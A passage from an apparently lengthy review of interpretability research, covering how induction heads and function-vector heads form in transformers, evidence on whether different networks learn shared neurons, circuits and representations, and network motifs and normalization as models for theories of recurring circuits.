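Bietti and colleagues then tracked each matrix in a simplified version of the network. The network learned the ordinary letter pairs first. In the induction circuit, the output-value matrix of the second layer learned before either attention pattern. Attention is almost uniform at the start, so the head receives an average of everything in the context. This average is imprecise but useful, because the correct letter must already be in it. Once the head can copy letters, attending to the right position improves its predictions, and the query-key matrices start to learn. When the researchers kept the output-value matrix fixed for the first 300 steps, the query-key matrices learned nothing in that time.

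They also proved that, in an idealized setting with unlimited data, three gradient steps are enough to form an induction head. The first step trains the second layer's output-value matrix, the second trains that layer's query-key matrix, and the third trains the first layer's query-key matrix. They call this order top-down because the part nearest the output learns first.

In their proof, the first layer learns to attend to the previous token in the third step, but the result covers only their artificial text with trigger letters. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, derived the same attention pattern from how tokens depend on one another. In the simplest version of their task, every sequence is a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities that change from sequence to sequence. They proved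 for a simplified two-layer transformer that the gradient of the first attention layer measures mutual information, which is how much one token reveals about another. Token 7 depends on token 5 only through token 6, so token 5 cannot reveal more about token 7 than token 6 does. The gradient is therefore largest for the token just before.

The theorem covers other patterns in which each token depends directly on at most one earlier token. If every second token depends on the one before it, as in a list of questions and answers, the first layer should learn to connect those pairs. Nichani and colleagues trained transformers on several such patterns, and the first layer's weights reproduced each one. In their theory, the induction head is a special case, and the dependencies in the data determine which circuit forms.

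### Why the change is sudden

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, traced the suddenness to how attention weights depend on scores. The network saw eight labeled items and had to label a ninth from the same class as one of them. There were 32 labels in all. The network could either memorize the label of every class or look up the answer in the context.

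The data determined how much the network memorized classes and how much it learned to look up labels. More classes, more variation within classes, and several items from one class in the same sequence all made memorizing harder and favoured looking up. When a few classes were common and many were rare, as with words in a language, the network memorized the common classes and also learned to look up labels.

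Reddy reduced the induction head to two numbers. Here a is the strength of the first layer's preference for the previous token, and b is the strength of the second layer's matching. The attention on the correct label is then approximately

eʸ / (eʸ + 16), where y = b × eᵃ / (eᵃ + 8)

Putting numbers into this formula shows how little either layer achieves alone.

| First layer (a) | Second layer (b) | Attention on the correct label |
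|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 0 | 5 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 88% |

The loss therefore has a nearly flat region that ends in a steep drop. A third quantity, how strongly the final classifier uses the labels it receives, moves the network towards that drop. The network can raise its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8 by picking any label from the context. As it slowly learns to do this, the gradients for a and b grow until a and b rise quickly.

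If this explanation is right, the slow phase should vanish and the induction head should form unreliably when every label appears in every sequence, because picking a label from the context is then no better than guessing. Reddy confirmed this in the full two-layer network.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a partial solution that delayed the full one, the opposite of Reddy's result. Their transformers learned Markov chains with two or three symbols. The models first gave every symbol the same probability, then used the frequency of each symbol in the sequence, and finally switched abruptly to the frequency of each pair of adjacent symbols. When the training data made single-symbol frequencies useless, the final solution formed faster. Reddy's partial solution may help because it trains a classifier that the induction head also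 needs, whereas counting single symbols could reduce the loss without preparing the rest of the circuit. These results don't yet support a general rule that learning an easier solution speeds up learning a harder one.

Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model of the same Markov chain task. They predicted that, partway through training, its first layer would favour looking back an odd number of tokens, although only looking back one token is useful. They then saw this bias in ordinary transformers trained on the task, and such a strange prediction is unlikely to be right by chance.

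### From artificial tasks to language

These experiments used a few dozen symbols at most, or artificial items, and language models learn from tens of thousands of different tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a rule that works on real text. They trained language models with different batch sizes B (the number of texts per update) and context sizes C (the number of tokens per text), and recorded the update U at which induction heads began to form:

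U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each per update, the rule predicts about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

The rule shows that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a longer context delays the induction head in artificial tasks. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured this delay in a task that requires recalling which items were paired. The time until the ability emerged grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so twice as many pairs took nearly five times as long. In real text, according to the rule, doubling the context reduces the number of updates needed by about a third,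 but raises the number of tokens by about 30% because each update uses twice as many. Longer stretches of real text also contain more repetition to learn from, whereas lengthening an artificial sequence mainly adds distractions.

Repetition was necessary for induction heads to form. Aoyama and colleagues found none when the context had 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of the texts contained a repeated pair of tokens. Above that level, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not make them form earlier. In artificial data, their formation depended mainly on how often pairs recur and how reliably the same second token follows the first. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) similarly argues that text generated from one fixed table of pair frequencies lacks the consistent repetition an induction head needs. A model trained on such text can do well by memorizing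 the table.

Induction heads can form suddenly even if the network doesn't suddenly encounter special data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to induction heads and found influential examples spread evenly over training. The heads still developed when the researchers replaced the examples seen during the transition with influential ones from earlier or later, and when they masked 95% of the examples in that period. This fits Reddy's model, in which slow progress eventually brings the network to a steep drop in the loss.

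### Function-vector heads

"In-context learning" more commonly means few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:". Literal copying cannot produce the answer, "Rome", because it doesn't appear in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose the definition based on loss instead because they considered it more general, and they expected it to correlate on average with performance on few-shot tasks.

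Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as "name the capital". To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer helped, inserted the average, and measured how much this restored the correct answer.

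"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each type had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. However, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads. This correlation probably misled earlier studies, because ablating the heads with the highest induction scores also removed some function-vector heads.

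Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated each type of head while keeping the top heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it considerably. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Much of the apparent contradiction came from using the name "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

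The ablations probably understate the role of induction in few-shot learning. The spared function-vector heads also had fairly high induction scores, and some may still do approximate matching like that Olsson and colleagues saw in translation. Induction heads also clearly remain essential for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences from patterns in the context. Ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired one with 3 billion, whereas ablating as many random heads had little effect. This experiment did not separate out heads that also carry task information, but it shows that how much induction heads matter depends heavily on the task.

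In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

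They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads without strong induction scores still does considerable damage. Suppressing induction heads during training would be a better test than ablating them afterwards. If the stepping-stone account is right, some copying behaviour in a finished model may be a leftover from training, of the kind Saphra warned about.

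### Induction heads and the four tests

Induction heads appear in an unusually wide range of transformers, trained by different organizations on different data and at many sizes. The operation of matching and copying is the same across these models, but the wiring can differ. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second circuit in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. This variation fits weak universality better than strong universality. These studies covered only transformers, so they don't show whether other architectures form an equivalent.

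Researchers can safely predict that a new language model will contain induction heads, but predicting when they formed is harder. For Olsson and colleagues' small models, which used about a million tokens per update and texts of 8,192 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' rule gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but the observed change came at 1 to 3 billion. One possible reason is that Olsson and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the rule has no term for the learning rate. Its constants were fitted to past training runs, so it may need adjusting for runs set up differently.

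The derivations explain more than the timing rule does, but they apply to simpler networks. They show why the first layer attends to the previous token, why copying comes before matching and why the change is abrupt. No one has derived the exponents 0.37 and 0.62 from them, and they do not cover function-vector heads.

Researchers can also say fairly precisely when an induction head will not form, which they could not do for the modular addition circuit. To form one, an ordinary transformer needs either two attention layers or one enormously wide layer, and training text with enough reliable repetition. The limits of the claim about in-context learning were never this clear. It held best for small models and for one measure of the ability, which researchers learned only by testing larger models on a different measure.

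## How much is shared between large networks

Induction heads recur in many transformers, but they are a small part of what a large network learns. The claim that two large networks have learned "the same thing" has at least five possible meanings.

| What the networks may share | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Neurons | One neuron in each network responds to the same inputs |
| Features | A direction in each network represents the same property |
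| Circuits | Matching parts have matching connections |
| Algorithms | Both networks go through the same steps, whichever parts carry them out |
| Geometry | The same inputs lie close together in both networks' activations |

Similar geometry in two networks does not guarantee that they share individual neurons or an algorithm. Suppose a network with two neurons represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), while another represents them as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second arrangement is the first rotated by 45 degrees, so the geometry is identical, but no neuron in the second network responds to cats alone. Algorithms can also differ, as in Clock and Pizza networks, which both place numbers on circles but combine them differently.

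### Neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image network on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. For each neuron in one copy, the researchers searched the same layer of another copy for the neuron with the most strongly correlated activations. Matches were closest in the first layer, where correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, and poorest in the fourth.

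When Li and colleagues required every neuron to have its own partner in the other network, some matches became much worse. One possible reason is that one network might use six neurons for a group of face features where another uses five, which leaves one neuron without a partner. Li and colleagues also found groups of neurons that spanned the same subspace in different networks, although the individual directions differed. Researchers later found the same pattern in sparse autoencoders trained repeatedly on one model.

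In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and found the neuron in each other copy that correlated with it best. Some of the tens of thousands of candidates will correlate well by luck, so they subtracted the best correlation they could get from random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

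In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed the cutoff of 0.5, slightly more than 1%, compared with about 4% in the small version. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary, but the neurons that passed it were unusual in other ways. Most had a clear meaning, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. The researchers also found a neuron that raises or lowers the model's confidence while hardly changing which tokens it ranks highest.

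These copies shared their architecture and data, so networks that differ in more ways will probably share even fewer neurons. The result is strong evidence against strong universality at the level of neurons, but the networks may still share features spread over many neurons.

### Features

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to look for features that different language models share. In the simplest form of feature matching, researchers train one autoencoder on each model, run both models on the same text, and pair the features that become active in the same places.

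Features may fail to match because of the autoencoders rather than the models. Two autoencoders trained on the same copy of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, so a 25% match between two different models, by the same rule, might mean that the models differ very little. A figure for shared features therefore means little without a baseline from autoencoders trained repeatedly on one model. Comparing models from different families is harder still, because they often split the same text into different tokens.

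### Circuits and algorithms

Research on circuits has given a clearer result. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in language models from the Pythia family, which has 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. They used four simple tasks and models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they estimated how much each connection mattered and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

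One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. A second group, called S-inhibition heads, passes this information on.
3. Name-mover heads use it to attend to the other name, "Mary", and copy it. Copy-suppression heads also lower the score of the repeated name.

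The heads that did this work changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect each step accounted for at many points in training. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

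The same measures were high in the larger models. However, the model with 160 million parameters did not use one type of head that the others used to detect repeated names, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. The algorithm was therefore much more consistent across the networks than the circuit that implemented it.

The evidence for a shared algorithm is narrower than the title of Tigges and colleagues' paper suggests. They tracked the algorithm closely on only one of the four tasks. Their measures tested for steps they already knew, so other mechanisms could account for the rest of the effect. All the models had the same basic architecture and training data. The researchers also think harder tasks may show more variation because they allow more possible algorithms.

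### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one representation with a shared geometry, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which here stand for images and text.

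The researchers first compared 78 image models and found that those that performed well on more tasks represented images more alike. They then compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Their measure, called mutual nearest neighbours, asks whether a picture's closest neighbours in the image model are the same items as its caption's closest neighbours in the language model:

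score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours) / k

Huh and colleagues compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model with those in an image model. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that score, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's 10 neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a real difference.

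### Why the measure matters

Other measures, such as the commonly used centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare all the similarities between items at once. CKA also seemed to show convergence, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust this result. First, CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks, and it rises as the networks get wider relative to the number of items tested. Second, researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores could rise even if they had no more in common than less capable ones.

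To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and took as a threshold the score that only 5% of shuffled results exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

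Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry or the exact distances. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

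*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that this comparison changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduced a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction, this overlap also tended to rise with model size. When the shared links also had to be close in length, most of the overlap and much of the trend disappeared.

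The distinction between relations and distances is useful, but the minimum spanning tree is less global than it sounds. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Unsurprisingly, the tree measure and mutual nearest neighbours ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968.

A more damaging criticism is that the measured agreement depends on how many items are compared. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with far more than the original 1,024 pictures. With few pictures, two models may agree on a neighbour only because nothing closer is available. When there are millions to choose from, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Between one image model and one language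 model, the agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

When Koepke and colleagues instead kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the growing collection, the score remained stable. They concluded that image and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. The original test used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so even the "local" agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction was fairly coarse.

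*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because a larger collection brings the ten nearest neighbours closer to each item and so makes the test stricter. This is true, but scale cannot explain the whole fall, because pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

Poor captions could also hide agreement. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions increased agreement, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two image models. They also reported that recent language models, ranked by reasoning ability, no longer follow the original trend. By contrast, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and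 informative. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows how much captions can matter. With single captions, a sentence model with 22 million parameters matched image models better than every 7-billion-parameter language model in the study. After a correction for caption noise in one dataset, it fell behind the Pythia models.

The dispute about the trend is unsettled, but Herbst and colleagues agree that image and language models resemble each other much less than models trained on the same kind of data do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since all 204 pairs in You and colleagues' study agreed significantly more than shuffled data. The critique's call for an analysis of how a system uses its representations is stronger.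 Two networks can place the same items close together but use them differently, and none of these measures would detect the difference.

### Three explanations of convergence

Networks might resemble each other because their data have the same structure. Huh and colleagues derived this for an idealized world in which every event has exactly one image and one caption. For some training methods, the best representation makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

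log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. This is large when two things occur together more often than chance would produce. In the idealized world, the probabilities are the same for images and captions, so both kinds of model arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and pictures cannot show much of what text expresses, so the derivation does not apply exactly. A test with colours gave some support. Colours that occur together in images, and colour words that occur together in text, led to roughly the same arrangement of colours, which also resembled human perception.

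A second explanation is that training favours certain solutions. Deep networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. If so, networks could converge on a simple representation even if it did not reflect reality especially well.

The networks might also resemble each other because they are built and trained in nearly the same way. Most of the models in these studies are transformers trained by gradient descent on internet data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers share design preferences, and that some designs succeed partly because they suit the available chips.

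Each of these explanations could account for part of the resemblance. To separate them, researchers would have to change one condition at a time and compare the new network with the original. The table shows whether each explanation alone predicts that the two networks would still resemble each other.

| Change to the new network | Structure in the data | Bias of the training method | Near-identical recipes |
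|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture and separately collected data about the same things | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same recipe, but data with a different structure | No | Yes | Yes |
| New training method, same data and accuracy | Yes | No | Partly |

The comparison in the middle row is the most informative because it separates the structure of the data from both rival explanations. None of the studies of large networks described here includes it. Gurnee and colleagues changed only the random start, and Tigges and colleagues changed mainly the size. Comparing image models with language models changes the kind of data, but captions describe the same things as the pictures.

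Results from small networks support more than one explanation of why a network learns a particular circuit. When Nichani and colleagues changed which tokens depended on which, their transformers learned different attention patterns, as expected if the data determine the circuit. But Zhong and colleagues shifted networks from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm by changing only the attention, not the data.

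*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* counts behaviour shared by many networks as evidence that a theory is possible, because it helps identify what needs explaining. A general theory would have little to explain if networks had nothing in common, but a list of what they share is not yet a theory. For example, Tigges and colleagues found that name-mover heads appear after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes, but this regularity does not explain why the heads appear then. The researchers suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and that the timing is similar because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text. Unlike the regularity, this suggestion leads to a prediction about models that haven't been trained yet: if the training text rarely required a model to choose between two names, the heads should appear later.

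## Recurring circuit patterns as theory of limited scope

Tigges and colleagues' suggestion about when name-mover heads appear covers one kind of circuit, and it could be correct even if no theory ever covers a whole network. The sociologist Robert Merton recommended theories of about this scope. *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range* (1949) places them between the working hypotheses of everyday research and an all-inclusive system that would explain every regularity in social life. Merton thought it was too early for such a system, and compared expecting one to expecting Einstein to follow directly after Kepler.

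A middle-range theory starts from a simple idea and leads to predictions that could fail. One of Merton's examples is relative deprivation, the idea that people judge their situation by comparing it with other people's. The theory predicts that a family with serious losses in a disaster may feel less deprived if its neighbours lost even more, whereas common sense suggests that families feel worse the more they lose. Research on disaster survivors supported this prediction.

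Merton also distinguished a theory from an empirical generalization, which only summarizes an observed regularity. "Many transformers contain induction heads" is an empirical generalization. A theory would consist of assumptions from which that regularity and others follow. For a recurring circuit pattern, it would have to identify the pattern's function and the conditions under which the pattern should appear. It would also need a null model, which describes how often the pattern would occur by chance.

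### The feed-forward loop

Biologists have a well-developed theory of this kind about small wiring patterns in cells. *Network Motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002) defined a motif as a pattern of connections that occurs significantly more often in a network than in randomized versions of it. One network in the paper, with 424 nodes and 519 connections, showed which genes in *E. coli* switch which others on or off.

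To randomize such a network, a program picks two arrows, A → B and C → D, and swaps their targets to get A → D and C → B. After many swaps the wiring is random, but every gene has as many incoming and outgoing arrows as before. The program then compares the counts:

z = (count in the real network − average count in randomized networks) / standard deviation

In a feed-forward loop, X controls Y, and both X and Y control Z. Milo and colleagues counted 40 of these loops in the *E. coli* gene network, compared with 7 ± 3 in randomized networks, a z-score of about 10. The yeast gene network and the network of neurons in a small worm also had more of these loops than expected, whereas food webs had different motifs.

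The loop can filter out brief signals. Suppose that Z switches on only when X is active and there is enough of protein Y. When a signal activates X, the amount of Y rises towards its maximum:

Y(t) = Y_max × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

where h is the half-life of Y. If h is 30 minutes and Z needs half the maximum, a 10-minute signal raises Y to only 21%, and Z stays off. A 60-minute signal switches Z on halfway through. When the signal ends, X becomes inactive and the cell stops making Z at once. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested this in living bacteria in 2003, using the genes for digesting the sugar arabinose. These genes switched on about 20 minutes late when the signal appeared, but switched off without delay.

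If the two routes to Z have opposite effects, the loop instead speeds up the response, according to *The Regulatory Network of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Dekel, Mangan and Alon (2005) worked out that evolution should favour the filtering version in environments where a cell receives both short and long signals. The theory therefore includes a null model, a tested function and a condition under which evolution should favour the circuit.

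### Three objections to motifs

Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected in 2004 that the result depends on the null model. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, which is enough to create many triangles, and the random swaps used in the null model break these up. A pattern can therefore look special just because the null model ignores distance. Uri Alon, whose laboratory led the work on motifs, replied with Shalev Itzkovitz in 2005. If the three arrows of a triangle point in random directions, six of the eight possible arrangements are feed-forward loops and two are cycles. Itzkovitz and Alon showed that any rule based on distance alone gives this three-to-one ratio, and that such rules did not fully account for the motifs in real neuronal networks.

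A second dispute is about whether a motif's structure determines its function. In a bi-fan, two regulators both control the same two targets. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, modelled five bi-fan variants under steady and pulsed signals and concluded that structure does not determine function. *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*, a 2026 review, still holds that each motif has distinct roles and that experiments in living cells have confirmed them. Alon's side can answer the 2006 result by saying that a motif's function also depends on whether each connection activates or represses its target, and on how the target combines its inputs. For example, if either X or Y is enough to keep Z on, the feed-forward loop delays switching Z off instead of switching it on. This answer works for the feed-forward loop, but it implies that the wiring alone is not enough to identify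 a function.

Motifs might also arise without selection. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, it often duplicates the gene's connections too. Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that mutation and chance could produce familiar motifs. But Gavin Conant and Andreas Wagner had found in 2003 that many feed-forward loops evolved independently rather than by copying an ancestral loop. Camas and Poyatos partly reconcile the two sides by showing that a regulator's tendency to form feed-forward loops in *E. coli* depends on how many genes it controls, so some loops may be by-products of having many targets.

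### Normalization in the brain

Neuroscientists have a different kind of recurring pattern, an equation that fits many parts of the brain. In *Normalization as a canonical neural computation* (2012), Matteo Carandini and David Heeger described neurons whose response is divided by the combined activity of a group:

R_j = γ D_jⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ D_kⁿ)

D_j is the input that drives neuron j, R_j is its response, and γ, σ and n are constants. The sum includes every neuron in the group. The table shows two neurons with γ = 100, σ = 10 and n = 2.

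| Inputs | Response of neuron 1 | Response of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 and 20 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 20 and 40 | 19.0 | 76.2 |
| 100 and 200 | 20.0 | 79.8 |

Neuron 1 responds less when neuron 2 is active. When both inputs grow tenfold, from 10 and 20 to 100 and 200, the responses hardly change and their ratio stays at one to four. In vision, this lets neurons represent a pattern in much the same way at low and high contrast.

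Carandini and Heeger reported that the equation fits neurons in the retina, several visual areas, the auditory cortex and the fruit fly's olfactory system. It also describes how some neurons combine input from different senses, represent the value of choices and change their responses with attention. The biological mechanism for the division seems to differ from one system to another.

In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that normalization is explanatory because of its computational role. Neighbouring visual neurons often carry overlapping information, and dividing by their combined activity removes some of the repetition. This is a reason for many systems to normalize, and adding details about ion channels would not improve it. Chirimuuta rejects the view that a model explains only if its parts correspond to parts of a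 mechanism. A mechanist could reply that the equation gives causal information, since it implies that driving one neuron harder will weaken its neighbours' responses. Both can be right, because Chirimuuta is explaining why so many systems normalize, while the mechanist is explaining why a particular neuron's response fell.

Normalization shows how a theory of circuits could cover networks with different wiring, but the theory would have to be about something networks learn. Transformers compute attention weights using a very similar division. Engineers built that division in, so finding it in every transformer is no evidence about what training produces.

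### Equivariance and unions in image networks

Olah and colleagues borrowed the word "motif" from systems biology for patterns they saw repeatedly in InceptionV1. In one motif, equivariance, transforming the input moves the activity to a corresponding neuron. For example, rotating a curve moves the activity to the curve detector for the new orientation. These detectors' weights are approximately rotated copies of one another, so describing one detector's weights and how to rotate them covers the whole family.

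Another motif is a union over cases. InceptionV1 detects dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right along separate paths, which inhibit each other. A later neuron responds to either orientation. This arrangement is more selective than detecting a snout and fur anywhere in the image, because each path can require the snout to be on the correct side of the head.

These motifs have plausible functions, and they should form when the training images show the same things at several angles. One could test this by training a network on photographs in which every dog faces left. The path for right-facing heads should then fail to develop.

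### Successor heads and copy suppression

Language models also contain recurring attention heads that do more specific jobs than induction heads. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described successor heads, which turn a token into the next one in an ordered list, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "May" into "June". They found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In different models, the heads relied on features for a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10). Replacing one of these features with another changed the head's output accordingly.

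Successor heads hardly need to be compared with a null model, because a random matrix would almost never get the order of numbers, days and months right at once. But the researchers who discovered these heads showed that they recur without deriving the conditions under which they should. Later work on Llama by Feucht and colleagues suggests that decimal text may be one such condition, since the neurons that add numbers in Llama also follow periods that suit decimal numerals. If decimal text is the cause, a model trained on text with base-12 numerals should instead learn features for remainders after division by 12.

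Copy suppression has the better theory. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a token's score if the token has already appeared in the text and earlier layers predict it. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again by copying it. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers the word's score, which helps the model predict "war". This account explained 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

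The same idea accounts for two findings that earlier research had left unexplained, which fits Merton's view that a theory should explain several known regularities from one assumption. Several studies had found heads that consistently favoured the wrong answer, which makes sense if the heads restrain copying that usually goes too far. Other studies had found that models partly recover when researchers ablate an important head. If that head was a copier, removing it leaves less copying for the suppressing heads to undo, and McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the recovery on one narrow task to this.

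It is less clear how far the account extends. In GPT-2 Small, the negative heads attend to both names in a sentence about two people. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that the main negative head in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The heads in both models suppress tokens, but the larger model's head seems more selective.

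### One circuit for two tasks

Merullo and colleagues focused on the common criticism of circuit research that each circuit explains only one task. They compared the circuit that chooses between two names with the one GPT-2 Medium uses to name an object's colour. In one example, the prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

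Like the name circuit, the colour circuit uses a repeated word to guide mover heads. In the colour circuit, the repetition determines where the movers attend rather than which word they avoid, and content-gatherer heads pass on this information. The two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two.

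Some heads might matter for any task, so other tasks are a fairer comparison than random heads. Two less similar tasks, completing a range of years and naming capital cities, shared only 17% to 25% of their components with the name or colour circuit.

The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The heads that suppress the wrong name were active in this task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues made three of these heads and the negative head act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the explanation of the name circuit predicts. This result is much stronger evidence for a shared algorithm than the overlap between the two circuits.

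The overlap shrank in larger models. The tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, though many of the heads in GPT-2 XL were still movers. A theory about the roles of heads could therefore still apply to larger models, even though a list of particular heads would not.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on overlap. The study used automatic methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models. With one method, circuits for different tasks shared on average 56% of the components that appeared in either. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits that two methods found for the same task shared just 23% of their components.

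Most of the shared components in the model they examined closely were whole layers of neurons, which probably do general work that every task needs. This result does not refute Merullo and colleagues' figure of 78%, which counts only attention heads. When individual neurons were compared, ablating a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating another task's, but typically only about 4% of the neurons important for one example recurred in at least half of the others. Whether a circuit appears to recur therefore depends heavily on whether the units compared are layers, attention heads or individual neurons.

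### Automated searches

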